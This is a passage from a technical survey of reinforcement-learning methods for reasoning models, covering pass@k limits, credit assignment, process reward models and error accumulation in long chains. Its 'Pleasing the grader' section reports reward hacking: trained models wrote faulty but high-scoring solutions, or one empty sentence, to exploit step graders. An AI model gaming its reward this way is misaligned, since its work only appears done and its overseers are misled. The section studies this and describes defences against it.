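Yuan and colleagues attribute the losses to which problems training focuses on. If one of eight answers is correct, the model's success rate on that problem is probably around one in eight, so 256 attempts would almost certainly solve it. Further training on the problem can raise pass@1, but pass@256 is already near its maximum. The training also makes the model's answers less varied, so the model becomes less likely to solve problems that it can solve only by a rare approach.

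Yuan and colleagues tested this by updating the model only on problems for which all eight answers were wrong. GRPO provides no training signal on these problems because it subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, leaving zero. They instead gave every wrong answer a reward of −1 and did not subtract the average. Training then made the sampled wrong answers less likely, which left more probability for answers the model had not tried. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. They developed the idea into a full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which gives most weight to problems the model has not yet solved.

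| | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| BBG | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

The ten-point gain on the AIME is three more problems out of 30. On two other benchmarks, pass@256 was equal to the base model's or 0.2 points higher. BBG provides stronger evidence that training can avoid losing solutions than that it finds many new ones.

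Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traces the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight answers contain no correct one. Meanwhile, training on other problems changes the same parameters, so the model may lose the rare correct chain before training reinforces it.

Zhou's remedy treats unsolved problems in nearly the opposite way to BBG. If the base model fails a problem eight times out of eight, the method stops training for better answers to it and only penalises the model for moving away from the base model. In three training runs with Qwen2.5-7B, it scored higher than GRPO at both k = 1 and k = 256. Zhou does not claim that the method discovers new solutions. Both it and BBG kept solutions that GRPO lost, so the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed seems to depend on how training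 is set up.

### Longer training and larger models

Researchers at NVIDIA argued in *ProRL* (2025) that reinforcement learning can expand what a model can solve if training runs longer and covers more kinds of task. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team suspected that earlier experiments had stayed within one subject, such as mathematics, and had stopped before the models explored enough. The team reported new reasoning patterns after prolonged training but acknowledged some loss in pass@k. Wen and colleagues also cite AceReason-Nemotron, which found statistically significant gains in pass@k up to k = 1,024, especially on recent programming problems.

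Yue and colleagues tracked pass@256 over a shorter training run than DeepSeek's. Its 450 steps used about 460,000 sampled answers, while R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model would eventually surpass its base model with more training. They found that sampling 32 answers per question instead of 8 slightly improved pass@k at large k. But pass@256 fell throughout most of their run, so more steps on the same 2,000 problems would probably not have helped. ProRL changed both the range of tasks and the length of training, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

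Most of this evidence comes from open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In slides for NeurIPS, Yue and colleagues report the same pattern in a preliminary test of Magistral-medium, a 2025 Mistral model that they describe as near the frontier. They also state their conclusion more cautiously in the slides, saying that current training rarely expands what a model can solve, and they limit this claim to methods used in the open-source community. Outsiders can't repeat the test on most commercial models because it requires access to the base model.

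### Combining skills

Experiments with artificial tasks avoid some of these difficulties, because researchers can control what a model knows before reinforcement learning starts. They can then test whether a model that has learned two skills separately can learn to apply one to the result of the other. A long serial computation consists of many such combinations.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Lifan Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine functions it already knew. The functions change strings of letters. For example, if g doubles the last letter and f reverses the string, f(g(cat)) is "ttac". *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reuses 24 of these functions. Its prompts name the functions without defining them, so the model must already know what each one does.

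In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) got a different result with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Their problems use arithmetic that wraps around at 11, with an unfamiliar symbol for each number from 0 to 10. Some problems give a starting number and ask for the result of several operations. Others give the result and ask for the starting number, a task they call inversion.

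The researchers first fine-tuned three versions of the model on problems with two to five operations. One learned to work forwards through the operations, one learned to undo them from the end, and one was trained on both methods. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy on problems with six to nine operations.

| Methods taught | Before reinforcement learning | After training on 2–5 operations | After training on 6–9 operations |
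|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The version that could use both methods improved mostly by learning to choose the right one for each problem. The versions that could use only one never learned the other.

Selection doesn't explain everything, though. On the longer inversion problems, the backwards version improved from 38.9% to 96.0%. It used the same method as before but could now carry it through more steps without a mistake. This is direct evidence that training can extend serial reasoning, at least for a method the model already uses.

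In a further experiment, each problem had several parts, and each part used the answer to the one before. When the fine-tuning had included two-part examples, reinforcement learning substantially improved accuracy on problems with three to five parts. Without those examples, it did not improve accuracy, even though the model could solve the parts separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this result is in tension with Lifan Yuan and colleagues' findings. The difference may be that Yuan's string models already combined functions correctly now and then, which gave training something to reinforce.

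Practising skills separately does not seem to be enough for models to learn to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills in isolation. The models often exceeded 69% accuracy on the separate skills but mostly failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, and recommends prioritising multi-step problems.

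### When correct chains are too rare to sample

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce a correct chain after the model has written one. Some sceptics argue that this rules out learning to solve very hard problems. A model that can't choose sensible subproblems might need a million attempts, each a million tokens long, to prove a difficult theorem once, so training would never get started.

Small experiments confirm that training can stall in this way. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), researchers rewarded models for producing a particular quotation. Qwen2-7B started out producing it about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for 40 steps, and then learned to produce it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned. At those starting rates, a group of eight answers would contain at least one success about 25% of the time for Qwen2-7B,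 but only 4% of the time for Qwen3-1.7B. The two models also differ in size and design, so the experiment doesn't establish the exact starting success rate a model needs to learn.

The usual reply is that training can start with easier problems. Suppose a model gets each step of a problem right 70% of the time and can't recover from mistakes. It will solve a 50-step problem about once in 56 million attempts, but a five-step problem 17% of the time. If practice on the short problems raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will solve the long one about once in 13 attempts, without having learned any new kind of step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains the gains from reinforcement learning this way, and concludes that improving existing skills can let a model solve problems it previously couldn't.

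This makes it harder to distinguish selecting reasoning the base model could already do from creating new reasoning. It also suggests that pass@k may understate what training does for long chains, because most benchmarks in these studies contain problems that a base model can solve within a few hundred attempts.

Theory gives the reply some support. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) cites a proof that the training signal can become exponentially small as problems get longer, and that a mixture of difficulties can let a model progress from easier problems to harder ones. In experiments by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, a model that had learned both methods on problems with two to five operations went on to solve nearly all problems with six to fifteen. The training problems had to be harder than those the model had already practised. More training on two to five operations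 made versions of the model that had learned only one method slightly worse on longer problems.

Sceptics answer that easier problems can make familiar kinds of step more reliable, but cannot supply a kind of step that the model never takes. The same experiments support this on a small scale. The version that knew only the forwards method scored 10.7% on the longer inversion problems before reinforcement learning and 11.0% after it, while guessing among eleven symbols would score about 9%. Many of its successes must have been guesses, so there was little sound reasoning to reinforce. In *OMEGA*, accuracy also stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

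A model can get such steps by imitating a stronger model or seeing a few examples. Yu and colleagues found that, on tasks where the chain of thought had stopped mattering, several dozen worked solutions were enough to make reinforcement learning effective again.

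## Rewarding the steps that matter

GRPO gives every token in a chain of thought the same credit for a right answer and the same blame for a wrong one. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps led to the right or wrong answer. Doing this well might let training strengthen useful steps sooner and stop reinforcing useless ones.

### One reward for thousands of tokens

Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens and solves a problem because of one clever substitution. GRPO gives the substitution no more credit than the opening remarks. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states this as a theorem.

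Equal credit still works on average, because the changes to useless tokens roughly cancel out, but this can take many answers. If one choice raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%, about 100 answers are enough to detect its effect. If success depends on many small choices that each raise the chance by 2 percentage points, detecting the effect of any one of them takes about 10,000 answers.

In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, Zhang (2026) calls equal credit a crude approximation that works for shorter chains. Chains range from about 500 tokens on grade-school problems to an average of about 23,000 for DeepSeek-R1 on the 2025 AIME.

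An outcome reward is also the same whether the model derived the correct answer or guessed it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that this encourages models to guess an answer to a science question and then check that it fits. Confirming this would require a controlled training experiment.

### Grading each step

A process reward model is a network that reads a problem and part of a solution, then scores the latest step. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) points out that feedback on steps can show where a solution went wrong and catch a mistake in a solution that still reached the right answer.

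In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark each step of model-written solutions to mathematics problems, then trained a network to predict the marks. The researchers used this network to choose among sampled solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the network's improvement over one trained on final answers at about 8%, and notes the high cost of the human labour.

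In a more controlled test, Lightman and colleagues trained graders on the same solutions with different labels, using a large process reward model in place of human markers. Graders trained on the model's step labels did best at every amount of data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Graders trained on its labels for whole solutions came second, and those trained on automatic checks of the final answer came third. Lightman and colleagues consider the whole-solution labels the fairer comparison with step labels, because the MATH dataset may exaggerate how often faulty reasoning reaches a right answer.

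Later methods replaced the human markers with sampling. In Zhang's account, Math-Shepherd has a model write several continuations from the end of each step, and labels the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer. With eight continuations per step, a 20-step solution needs 160. OmegaPRM reduces the number of continuations by divide and conquer. If continuations from the middle of a solution still succeed, the search can move to the second half. Finding the first fatal mistake among 64 steps this way takes about six checks.

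These labels show whether a model can still succeed after a step, not whether the step is correct, because a strong model may recover from a false step and a weak model may fail even when the step is sound.

When a chain of thought ends in a wrong answer during training, a grader can judge which steps were at fault. *Know When to Stop* (2026) describes one such method, VPPO, which finds the first wrong step, rewards the steps before it and penalises the rest. The paper also proposes its own method, which needs no grader and instead looks for points where the model's intermediate answer changes. This method can also penalise detours in chains that end correctly.

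How a method combines step scores affects what the model learns. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, which total 2.8. Adding ten trivial steps that each score 0.9 raises the total to 11.8, although the bad step is still there. PURE, a 2025 method that Zhang describes, uses the lowest score instead of the sum, so the score stays at 0.1 however many trivial steps are added.

### Pleasing the grader

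A process reward model learns from examples and makes mistakes. If its score is the reward, reinforcement learning favours any text that scores well, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2024 AIME problems with step scores as the only reward. They used two open graders in separate runs. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B estimates the chance of eventual success, so the reward was its score for the last step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first error, so the reward was its lowest score for any step.

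With the Skywork grader, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. The model had learned to write elaborate but faulty solutions. With the Qwen grader, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model wrote only one sentence, saying it would solve the problem step by step, and because that sentence contained no errors, the lowest score was perfect. Taking the lowest score, as PURE also does, stops a model from hiding a mistake, but the model can still earn a high reward by doing no mathematics.

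Tiwari and colleagues then had another model reword the Skywork-trained model's solutions to 2025 AIME problems without changing their mathematical content. The average score was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after, but fell to 0.472 when the solutions were reworded. Style therefore accounted for about 43% of the gain. The other 57% may not have come from better reasoning, since a grader can also give high scores to false content. In a separate test, inserting a false assumption into a solution lowered the Qwen grader's score by 0.78 on average, but a larger Skywork grader's score by only 0.15.

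This is a severe test because the model was small and could hardly solve any of the problems, so it had much more room to improve its style than its mathematics. Rewarding correct answers alongside the step scores would have made the one-sentence response less rewarding by comparison. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that models trained with step-level supervision can still learn to write "convincing but disconnected" steps, which look sound but have no bearing on the final answer.

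Researchers have tried several defences against this kind of exploitation. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using step scores as the main reward and uses a verifier to control when they count. *OPPO* (2026) notes that PRIME, which learns rewards for individual tokens, has to keep updating its reward model during training to prevent exploitation. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned grader with a program that checks each step against a declared form. This check is harder to fool, but most steps in an ordinary chain of thought have no form a program can check.

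### Predicting success from a partial chain

A value model estimates the chance that a partial chain will end in a correct answer. A step gets credit for how much it changes that chance. In one example, the reasoning model starts with a 40% chance of success and ends with a wrong answer.

| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the equation | 45% | +5 |
| Finds a useful substitution | 85% | +40 |
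| Copies a number incorrectly | 20% | −65 |
| Gives a wrong answer | 0% | −20 |

GRPO would discourage the substitution as strongly as the copying mistake. A good value model would encourage it.

PPO, the older method that GRPO simplifies, trains a second network to make these estimates. It calculates the advantage of token t as follows:

δ_t = r_t + γV_{t+1} − V_t

A_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

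V_t is the estimated value before token t, and r_t is the reward at token t, which is zero until the end of the answer. The discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight when it is below 1, but it is often 1 in this setting. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls the weight given to later changes in the estimate.

If γ is 1 and λ is 0.95, a change 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.6%. The training signal for early tokens in a long chain then comes almost entirely from the network's estimates, so errors in those estimates distort it. If λ is also 1, the formula reduces to the final reward minus V_t. This signal relies less on the estimates but is noisier.

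VinePPO replaces the second network with sampling. The model generates several continuations from a given point, and the share that succeed is the estimate. Zhang reports that VinePPO did better than ordinary PPO on GSM8K and MATH in its developers' tests, but sampling takes a lot of compute. Eight continuations from every token of a 10,000-token chain would mean 80,000 continuations. The estimates are also noisy. If the true chance of success is 50%, an estimate from eight continuations is typically off by about 18 percentage points, which can easily hide the effect of a single step.

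Segment Policy Optimization (SPO) saves computation by estimating the value only at boundaries between longer segments. Even this can take too much computation for agents, which are models that use tools over many turns. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces PROVER, which makes these estimates on only one selected successful attempt. It also compares PROVER with a version of GRPO that uses the same amount of sampling to generate extra full attempts. This control matters because extra samples could improve training even without better credit assignment.

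*OPPO* makes this estimate with less compute, using one extra forward pass per chain. It shows the model the correct answer and measures how this changes the probability of each token already in the chain. It treats a rise in a token's probability as evidence that the chain is heading towards the answer. The method requires a known answer, and it may favour tokens that hint at the answer over steps that help to derive it.

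Value networks can also make experiments hard to interpret. *FIPO* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that several PPO-based methods, including VAPO, start with a value network that was pretrained using models already trained on long chains of thought. Some of these methods' gains may therefore come from that earlier training.

### FIPO

FIPO (Future-KL Influenced Policy Optimization) gives different tokens different weights without a value network. Ma and colleagues, working with Alibaba's Qwen team, built it on DAPO, the variant of GRPO for long chains. For each token, FIPO adjusts the ordinary advantage according to how training has changed the probabilities of the tokens that follow.

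For each token k, FIPO calculates a shift, Δ_k, which is the logarithm of the token's current probability minus the logarithm of its probability when the model wrote it. It then calculates

FutureKL_t = sum from k = t to the end of M_k × γ^(k − t) × Δ_k

f_t = clip(exp(FutureKL_t), 1, 1.2)

new advantage = A × f_t

A positive FutureKL means that recent updates have made the token and the text after it more probable overall. The team used limits of 1 and 1.2 for its 32-billion-parameter model, so if a correct answer has an advantage of 1.73, its tokens can have advantages between 1.73 and about 2.08.

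The method has four safeguards:

- M_k is 0 for any token whose probability has risen by more than a set factor, typically at least 10, so extreme changes don't affect the sum. Otherwise M_k is 1.
- γ is 2^(−1/32), so a token's influence on the sum halves every 32 tokens.
- The clip function keeps the weight within its limits.
- The weight returns to 1 for tokens in wrong answers whose probability has risen too much.

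An early version without the safeguards became unstable at about step 70. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen team makes AI models think deeper with new algorithm* shows average response length falling from around 1,400 tokens to below 800.

The "future" in the formula is mostly the next few sentences, because a token 320 places later has only about a thousandth of the current token's weight. If every token in that stretch has become just 0.4% more probable, f_t reaches its maximum of 1.2. At the first update after sampling, the model is still the one that generated the answers, so no probabilities have shifted and FIPO is the same as DAPO.

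FutureKL also measures what training has changed, not what a token caused. A comma just before an important step is followed by almost the same text as the step itself, so it gets almost the same weight. FIPO's weights therefore roughly indicate which stretches of text matter, but can't show that a particular token led to success.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Base, which had not been trained on synthetic long chains of thought, on DAPO's public mathematics dataset. DAPO's average chain length levelled off at about 4,000 tokens, while FIPO's passed 10,000. FIPO's accuracy on the 2024 AIME peaked at 58% and settled at about 56%, compared with 50% for DAPO. The table gives the average accuracy over 32 attempts, the accuracy of the most common answer, and pass@32.

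| | AIME 2024, DAPO | AIME 2024, FIPO | AIME 2025, DAPO | AIME 2025, FIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 50% | 56% | 38% | 43% |
| Most common answer | 60% | 73% | 47% | 50% |
| pass@32 | 80% | 83% | 63% | 67% |

The gains in pass@32 are equal to one more problem on each 30-problem exam. Ma and colleagues accept that the method mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. They also used 1,024 answers in each update, double DAPO's usual 512, because this made training more stable. If the DAPO run kept the usual number, part of the gain may come from the larger number of answers.

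The FIPO paper concludes that its method turned the extra length into "genuine reasoning depth", because length and accuracy rose together during training. But this would also happen if training improved the model and separately made it write more. According to The Decoder, the model at first wrote empty plans, then single lines of reasoning that stopped at the first answer. Later it checked answers by other methods, and finally it recalculated large squares and reworked whole derivations several times. Much of the added text was therefore checking, which can improve accuracy without lengthening the series of necessary steps. A test at equal token budgets would show more clearly whether the reasoning itself had improved.

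Researchers don't agree on which tokens deserve more weight. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) also adjusts GRPO's credit token by token, but gives smaller weights to tokens with higher "counterfactual sensitivity". Its measure differs from FutureKL, so the methods don't directly contradict each other, but they rest on different intuitions about which tokens to favor.

### Several attempts at one problem

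A chain of thought often contains a failed attempt followed by a better one. In *Learning to Correct*, Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2026) study a setting where a checker marks each attempt right or wrong, and the model can use its earlier attempts when it tries again. The model stops when it succeeds or has made K attempts. The goal is to maximise Verification@K, the chance of success within K attempts. In pass@k, by contrast, the attempts are independent and can run in parallel.

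The simplest approach rewards every attempt in a chain that eventually succeeds. If the second attempt is correct, training also reinforces the first, which was wrong. Another approach is to judge each attempt separately, but this puts too much weight on early attempts. With two attempts,

Verification@2 = p₁ + (1 − p₁) × p₂

where p₁ is the chance that the first attempt succeeds and p₂ is the chance that the second succeeds after the first fails. If p₂ is 80%, raising p₁ from 50% to 60% raises the overall chance from 90% to 92%. If p₂ is only 20%, the same improvement raises it from 60% to 68%. The first attempt should therefore count less when the model is good at correcting its mistakes.

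Calibrated Attempt-Level GRPO, or CAL-GRPO, multiplies the advantage of each attempt by the estimated chance that all later attempts would fail. In the example, the first attempt gets a weight of 0.2 when p₂ is 80% and 0.8 when p₂ is 20%. The method estimates these chances from other chains in the same group, so it needs no extra samples.

Ildiz and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on MATH and on finding paths through small mazes. CAL-GRPO had the highest Verification@2 on MATH, mostly because the model got better at correcting a failed first attempt. Judging attempts separately led to the fewest attempts per problem. All the methods eventually solved nearly all the smallest mazes, but CAL-GRPO did so sooner. The MATH result comes from a single training run, while the results for the smallest and largest mazes are averages over five runs.

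A third task gives clearer evidence that the model learned from failure. A model trained on artificial examples had two attempts to find the shortest route through a network with a trap in one of two places, chosen at random. A model that guesses both times succeeds 75% of the time. To do better, it has to use the first failure to work out where the trap is. Accuracy levelled off at about 75% for a while with every method, and CAL-GRPO was the first to pass that level.

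The proof that CAL-GRPO's weights are right on average assumes that an attempt doesn't depend on what the earlier attempts contained. That assumption fails in the trap task and in any other task where the model learns from its mistakes, so the support for the method on those tasks is experimental. The method also needs a reliable checker between attempts, such as a set of tests for a program. New mathematics questions usually don't come with one.

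### Rewarding the shape of the reasoning

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, reward the structure of a chain without checking either its steps or its answer. Earlier studies had found that reasoning tends to be more accurate when its steps form a "small-world" network, in which neighbouring points are closely connected and any two points are only a few links apart. SARL, short for Structure Aware Reinforcement Learning, turns this pattern into a reward:

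1. The software divides the chain into steps, and a separate model converts each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It groups similar steps, so that calculations might form one group and checks another.
3. It links two groups whenever a step from one comes directly before or after a step from the other.
4. It scores the resulting network as

reward = C ÷ 2 + 1 ÷ (1 + L)

C measures how often two groups linked to the same group are also linked to each other. L is the average number of links on the shortest route between two groups. If three groups are all linked to one another, C and L are both 1, and the reward is 1. If four groups form a line, C is 0, L is about 1.67, and the reward is 0.375.

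Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 933 past AIME problems. The table compares SARL with a reward for correct answers and with two other methods that don't use known answers. All of them used GRPO. The averages cover four mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | AIME 2025 | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.7% | 64.5% | 5,737 |
| Correct answer | 46.7% | 71.7% | 4,034 |
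| Agreement with the most common answer (TTRL) | 42.9% | 71.1% | 4,154 |
| Low uncertainty (EMPO) | 44.6% | 71.5% | 4,185 |
| Structure (SARL) | 45.8% | 72.2% | 4,588 |

Four very different rewards produced almost the same average, so they may have had a common effect, possibly helping the model finish within the token limit. Before training, its responses to the 2025 AIME averaged 7,728 tokens, and the limit in training was 8,192. If the tests used the same limit, it would have cut off many answers, and any reward that shortened the chains would have raised accuracy. Each result also comes from a single run, so the half-point lead over the correct-answer reward is weak evidence of a real difference.

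The structure score contains some information about correctness. When Wang and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each 2025 AIME problem from the trained model and chose the one with the best structure, accuracy rose from 42% to 60%. Perfect selection would have reached 80%. But a model could raise its score by moving between kinds of step in the right pattern without making progress. One simple way to get a high score is to link every group to every other, but only about 0.14% of the trained model's responses did this. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could still exploit the reward in principle.

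### Outside mathematics and in larger models

Most of these gains were measured on mathematics and in models much smaller than the leading ones. FIPO's main test used a model with 32 billion parameters, CAL-GRPO's used one with 4 billion, and SARL's used models with 3 to 8 billion. SARL's advantage did not hold for every model. Its structure reward raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average accuracy from 18.7% to 20.7%, but the correct-answer reward raised it to 23.3%. The correct-answer reward was also slightly better for Qwen3-8B.

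It is also hard to predict how FIPO would affect other models, because Ma and colleagues deliberately started with a base model that had not learned from long chains of thought. Many developers now fine-tune on such chains before reinforcement learning, and the paper leaves open whether FIPO would help models trained this way. Ma and colleagues also don't expect FIPO's advantage over OpenAI's o1-mini in mathematics to extend to programming or symbolic logic.

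Larger models don't need finer credit to develop long chains. R1-Zero, with 671 billion parameters, did so with equal credit for every token. Finer credit might still let a large model learn more from the same number of answers. Testing this would require comparing methods using the same amount of compute, with several runs of each.

SARL provides some evidence from open-ended tasks, but its strength depends on which model judges the answers. On WildBench, a collection of real user requests, the GRPO version of SARL gained 9.1 points with GPT-4o as the judge, 5.3 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.8 with Claude 5 Sonnet. Scores from different judges aren't directly comparable, but the trained model scored higher than the original with all three. Wang and colleagues did not use human judges.

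Finer credit should matter most for agents. Zhang cites a software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. With equal credit, one bad decision on the third turn can penalize dozens of sensible later actions just as heavily. Zhang also cites a study in which PPO failed to learn a multi-turn task from a single final reward, while a method that assigned credit to individual turns succeeded. *PBSD* (2026) also calls equal credit inadequate for agents that run long searches.

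Credit is also harder to measure for agents. A correct step in algebra stays correct, but whether an agent was right to open a file may depend on what happens later. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) warns that models can exploit numerical scores for agents' steps, as they do in mathematics. Sampling continuations is also more difficult, because a fair comparison requires restoring the files, web pages and other conditions as they were at the time of the decision. Zhang shows that without this information, a record of the text and the final result may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt.

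## Keeping long chains correct

One wrong step can spoil a long serial computation, because every later step builds on it. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, the steps fail independently of one another, and the model never repairs a mistake. The chance of n correct steps in a row is then pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find how many steps a model can complete with a success rate of s:

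number of steps = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps with a 50% chance of no mistake | Chance of no mistake in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 | almost 0 |
| 99% | about 69 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | about 693 | 37% |
| 99.99% | about 6,931 | 90% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a test of single steps, but it makes the chain a model can complete ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

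Developers can try to lower the error rate, for instance by rewarding sound steps, or they can train the model to repair its errors. If a model gets 1% of its steps wrong but corrects nine out of ten of these errors, only 0.1% of its steps stay wrong. The chain length at which it has a 50% chance of leaving no error uncorrected then rises from 69 steps to 693. This gain outweighs the extra length even if the checks double the chain.

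Checks can also introduce errors. If the same model changes one correct step in every 1,000 to a wrong one, about 0.2% of its steps end up wrong, and the length at which a chain has a 50% chance of being entirely correct falls from 693 steps to about 350.

### Unequal and related errors

Steps in real problems vary in difficulty. Suppose a proof has nine routine steps that a model gets right 99.9% of the time and one difficult step that it gets right 20% of the time. The model will complete the proof about 20% of the time. Its average accuracy per step is 92%, and using that average in the formula would give 43%.

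Errors also tend to cluster. A model might misunderstand half of its problems and make mistakes on 2% of the steps in those and none in the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, so the formula predicts that only 0.1% of 693-step chains will be flawless, when half of them will be.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that the simple formula fitted real errors poorly. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 about 200,000 prompts covering eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list or doing arithmetic. In their alternative, small errors in attention add up over the length of the text, and the model writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. Accuracy depends on the length of the task, c, and on two numbers that they fit to each model and prompt. One, r, is a rate of noise, and the other, q, is roughly the number of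 different ways to go wrong. When q is 2, their formula simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 ÷ (r × c²))

The table compares the two formulas, with r chosen so that both give 50% at 69 steps.

| Steps | Independent errors, 99% per step | Errors that add up |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | almost 100% |
| 35 | 70% | 93% |
| 69 | 50% | 50% |
| 138 | 25% | 16% |
| 690 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

When errors accumulate, accuracy stays near 100% as tasks get longer, then drops quickly. The drop can look like a sudden loss of ability, even though only the length of the task has changed.

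The formula closely matched the results of most tests, deviated in some, and failed completely in one until Raju and Netrapalli changed the task. The match is weaker evidence for their explanation, because a version of the formula in which the errors add up as if they were unrelated fitted about as well.

### Carrying out a known plan

A model may fail at a long task because it doesn't know what to do, or because it makes a mistake while doing it. Sinha and colleagues ruled out the first cause by supplying everything the model needed. They gave it a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the result.

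Without a chain of thought, nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models got through more turns, although the task needed no extra knowledge.

Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. This could have happened because the text was getting longer or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

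DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B were still almost perfect at turn 100 when the record of earlier turns was error-free, but they did worse the more errors it contained. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Larger models coped better with long text but were still prone to self-conditioning.

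Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct answers rather than likely continuations. But the software also removed the chains of thought from earlier turns, and the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. The experiment shows that a reasoning model can be unaffected by mistakes in its past answers, but not that the same holds for a mistake in the chain it is still writing.

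Models without reasoning also did better when the researchers showed them only the most recent turns. Telling models to recheck their totals helped less. Gemma 3 improved at first, but the extra text soon filled the available space. Qwen3 with reasoning gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking.

In another test, the models received all the words at once. The researchers measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, no model they tested could handle more than six words. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four, while R1, which DeepSeek trained from the same base model, passed 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet with 432, Grok 4 with 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make about one mistake in 10,000 additions and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 2,000.

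These results measure the length of the work and not its serial depth, since a model could add the numbers in pairs. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, which a network of fixed depth probably can't compute for long lists. Without a chain of thought, the models could not multiply even two matrices, and reasoning again let them handle substantially more. But a model could also combine the matrices in pairs, as it could with the cup shuffles.

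Voting among several direct answers from Gemma 3 12B was a poor substitute for reasoning. It raised accuracy on the running totals only slightly, although the answers together used as many tokens as the model's chain of thought would have.

### Apple's puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) saw a similar decline on longer tasks and drew a more pessimistic conclusion. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, they tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg as a stopping place and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles its length. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone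 else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

Models without a chain of thought matched or outperformed reasoning models on small puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. Chains of thought got longer as the puzzles got larger until about that size, then got shorter, although the models mostly had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the solution method did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that current reasoning models may be running into fundamental barriers.

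Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi would also collapse with a constant error rate. The table is for a hypothetical model that gets each move right 99% of the time.

| Discs | Moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
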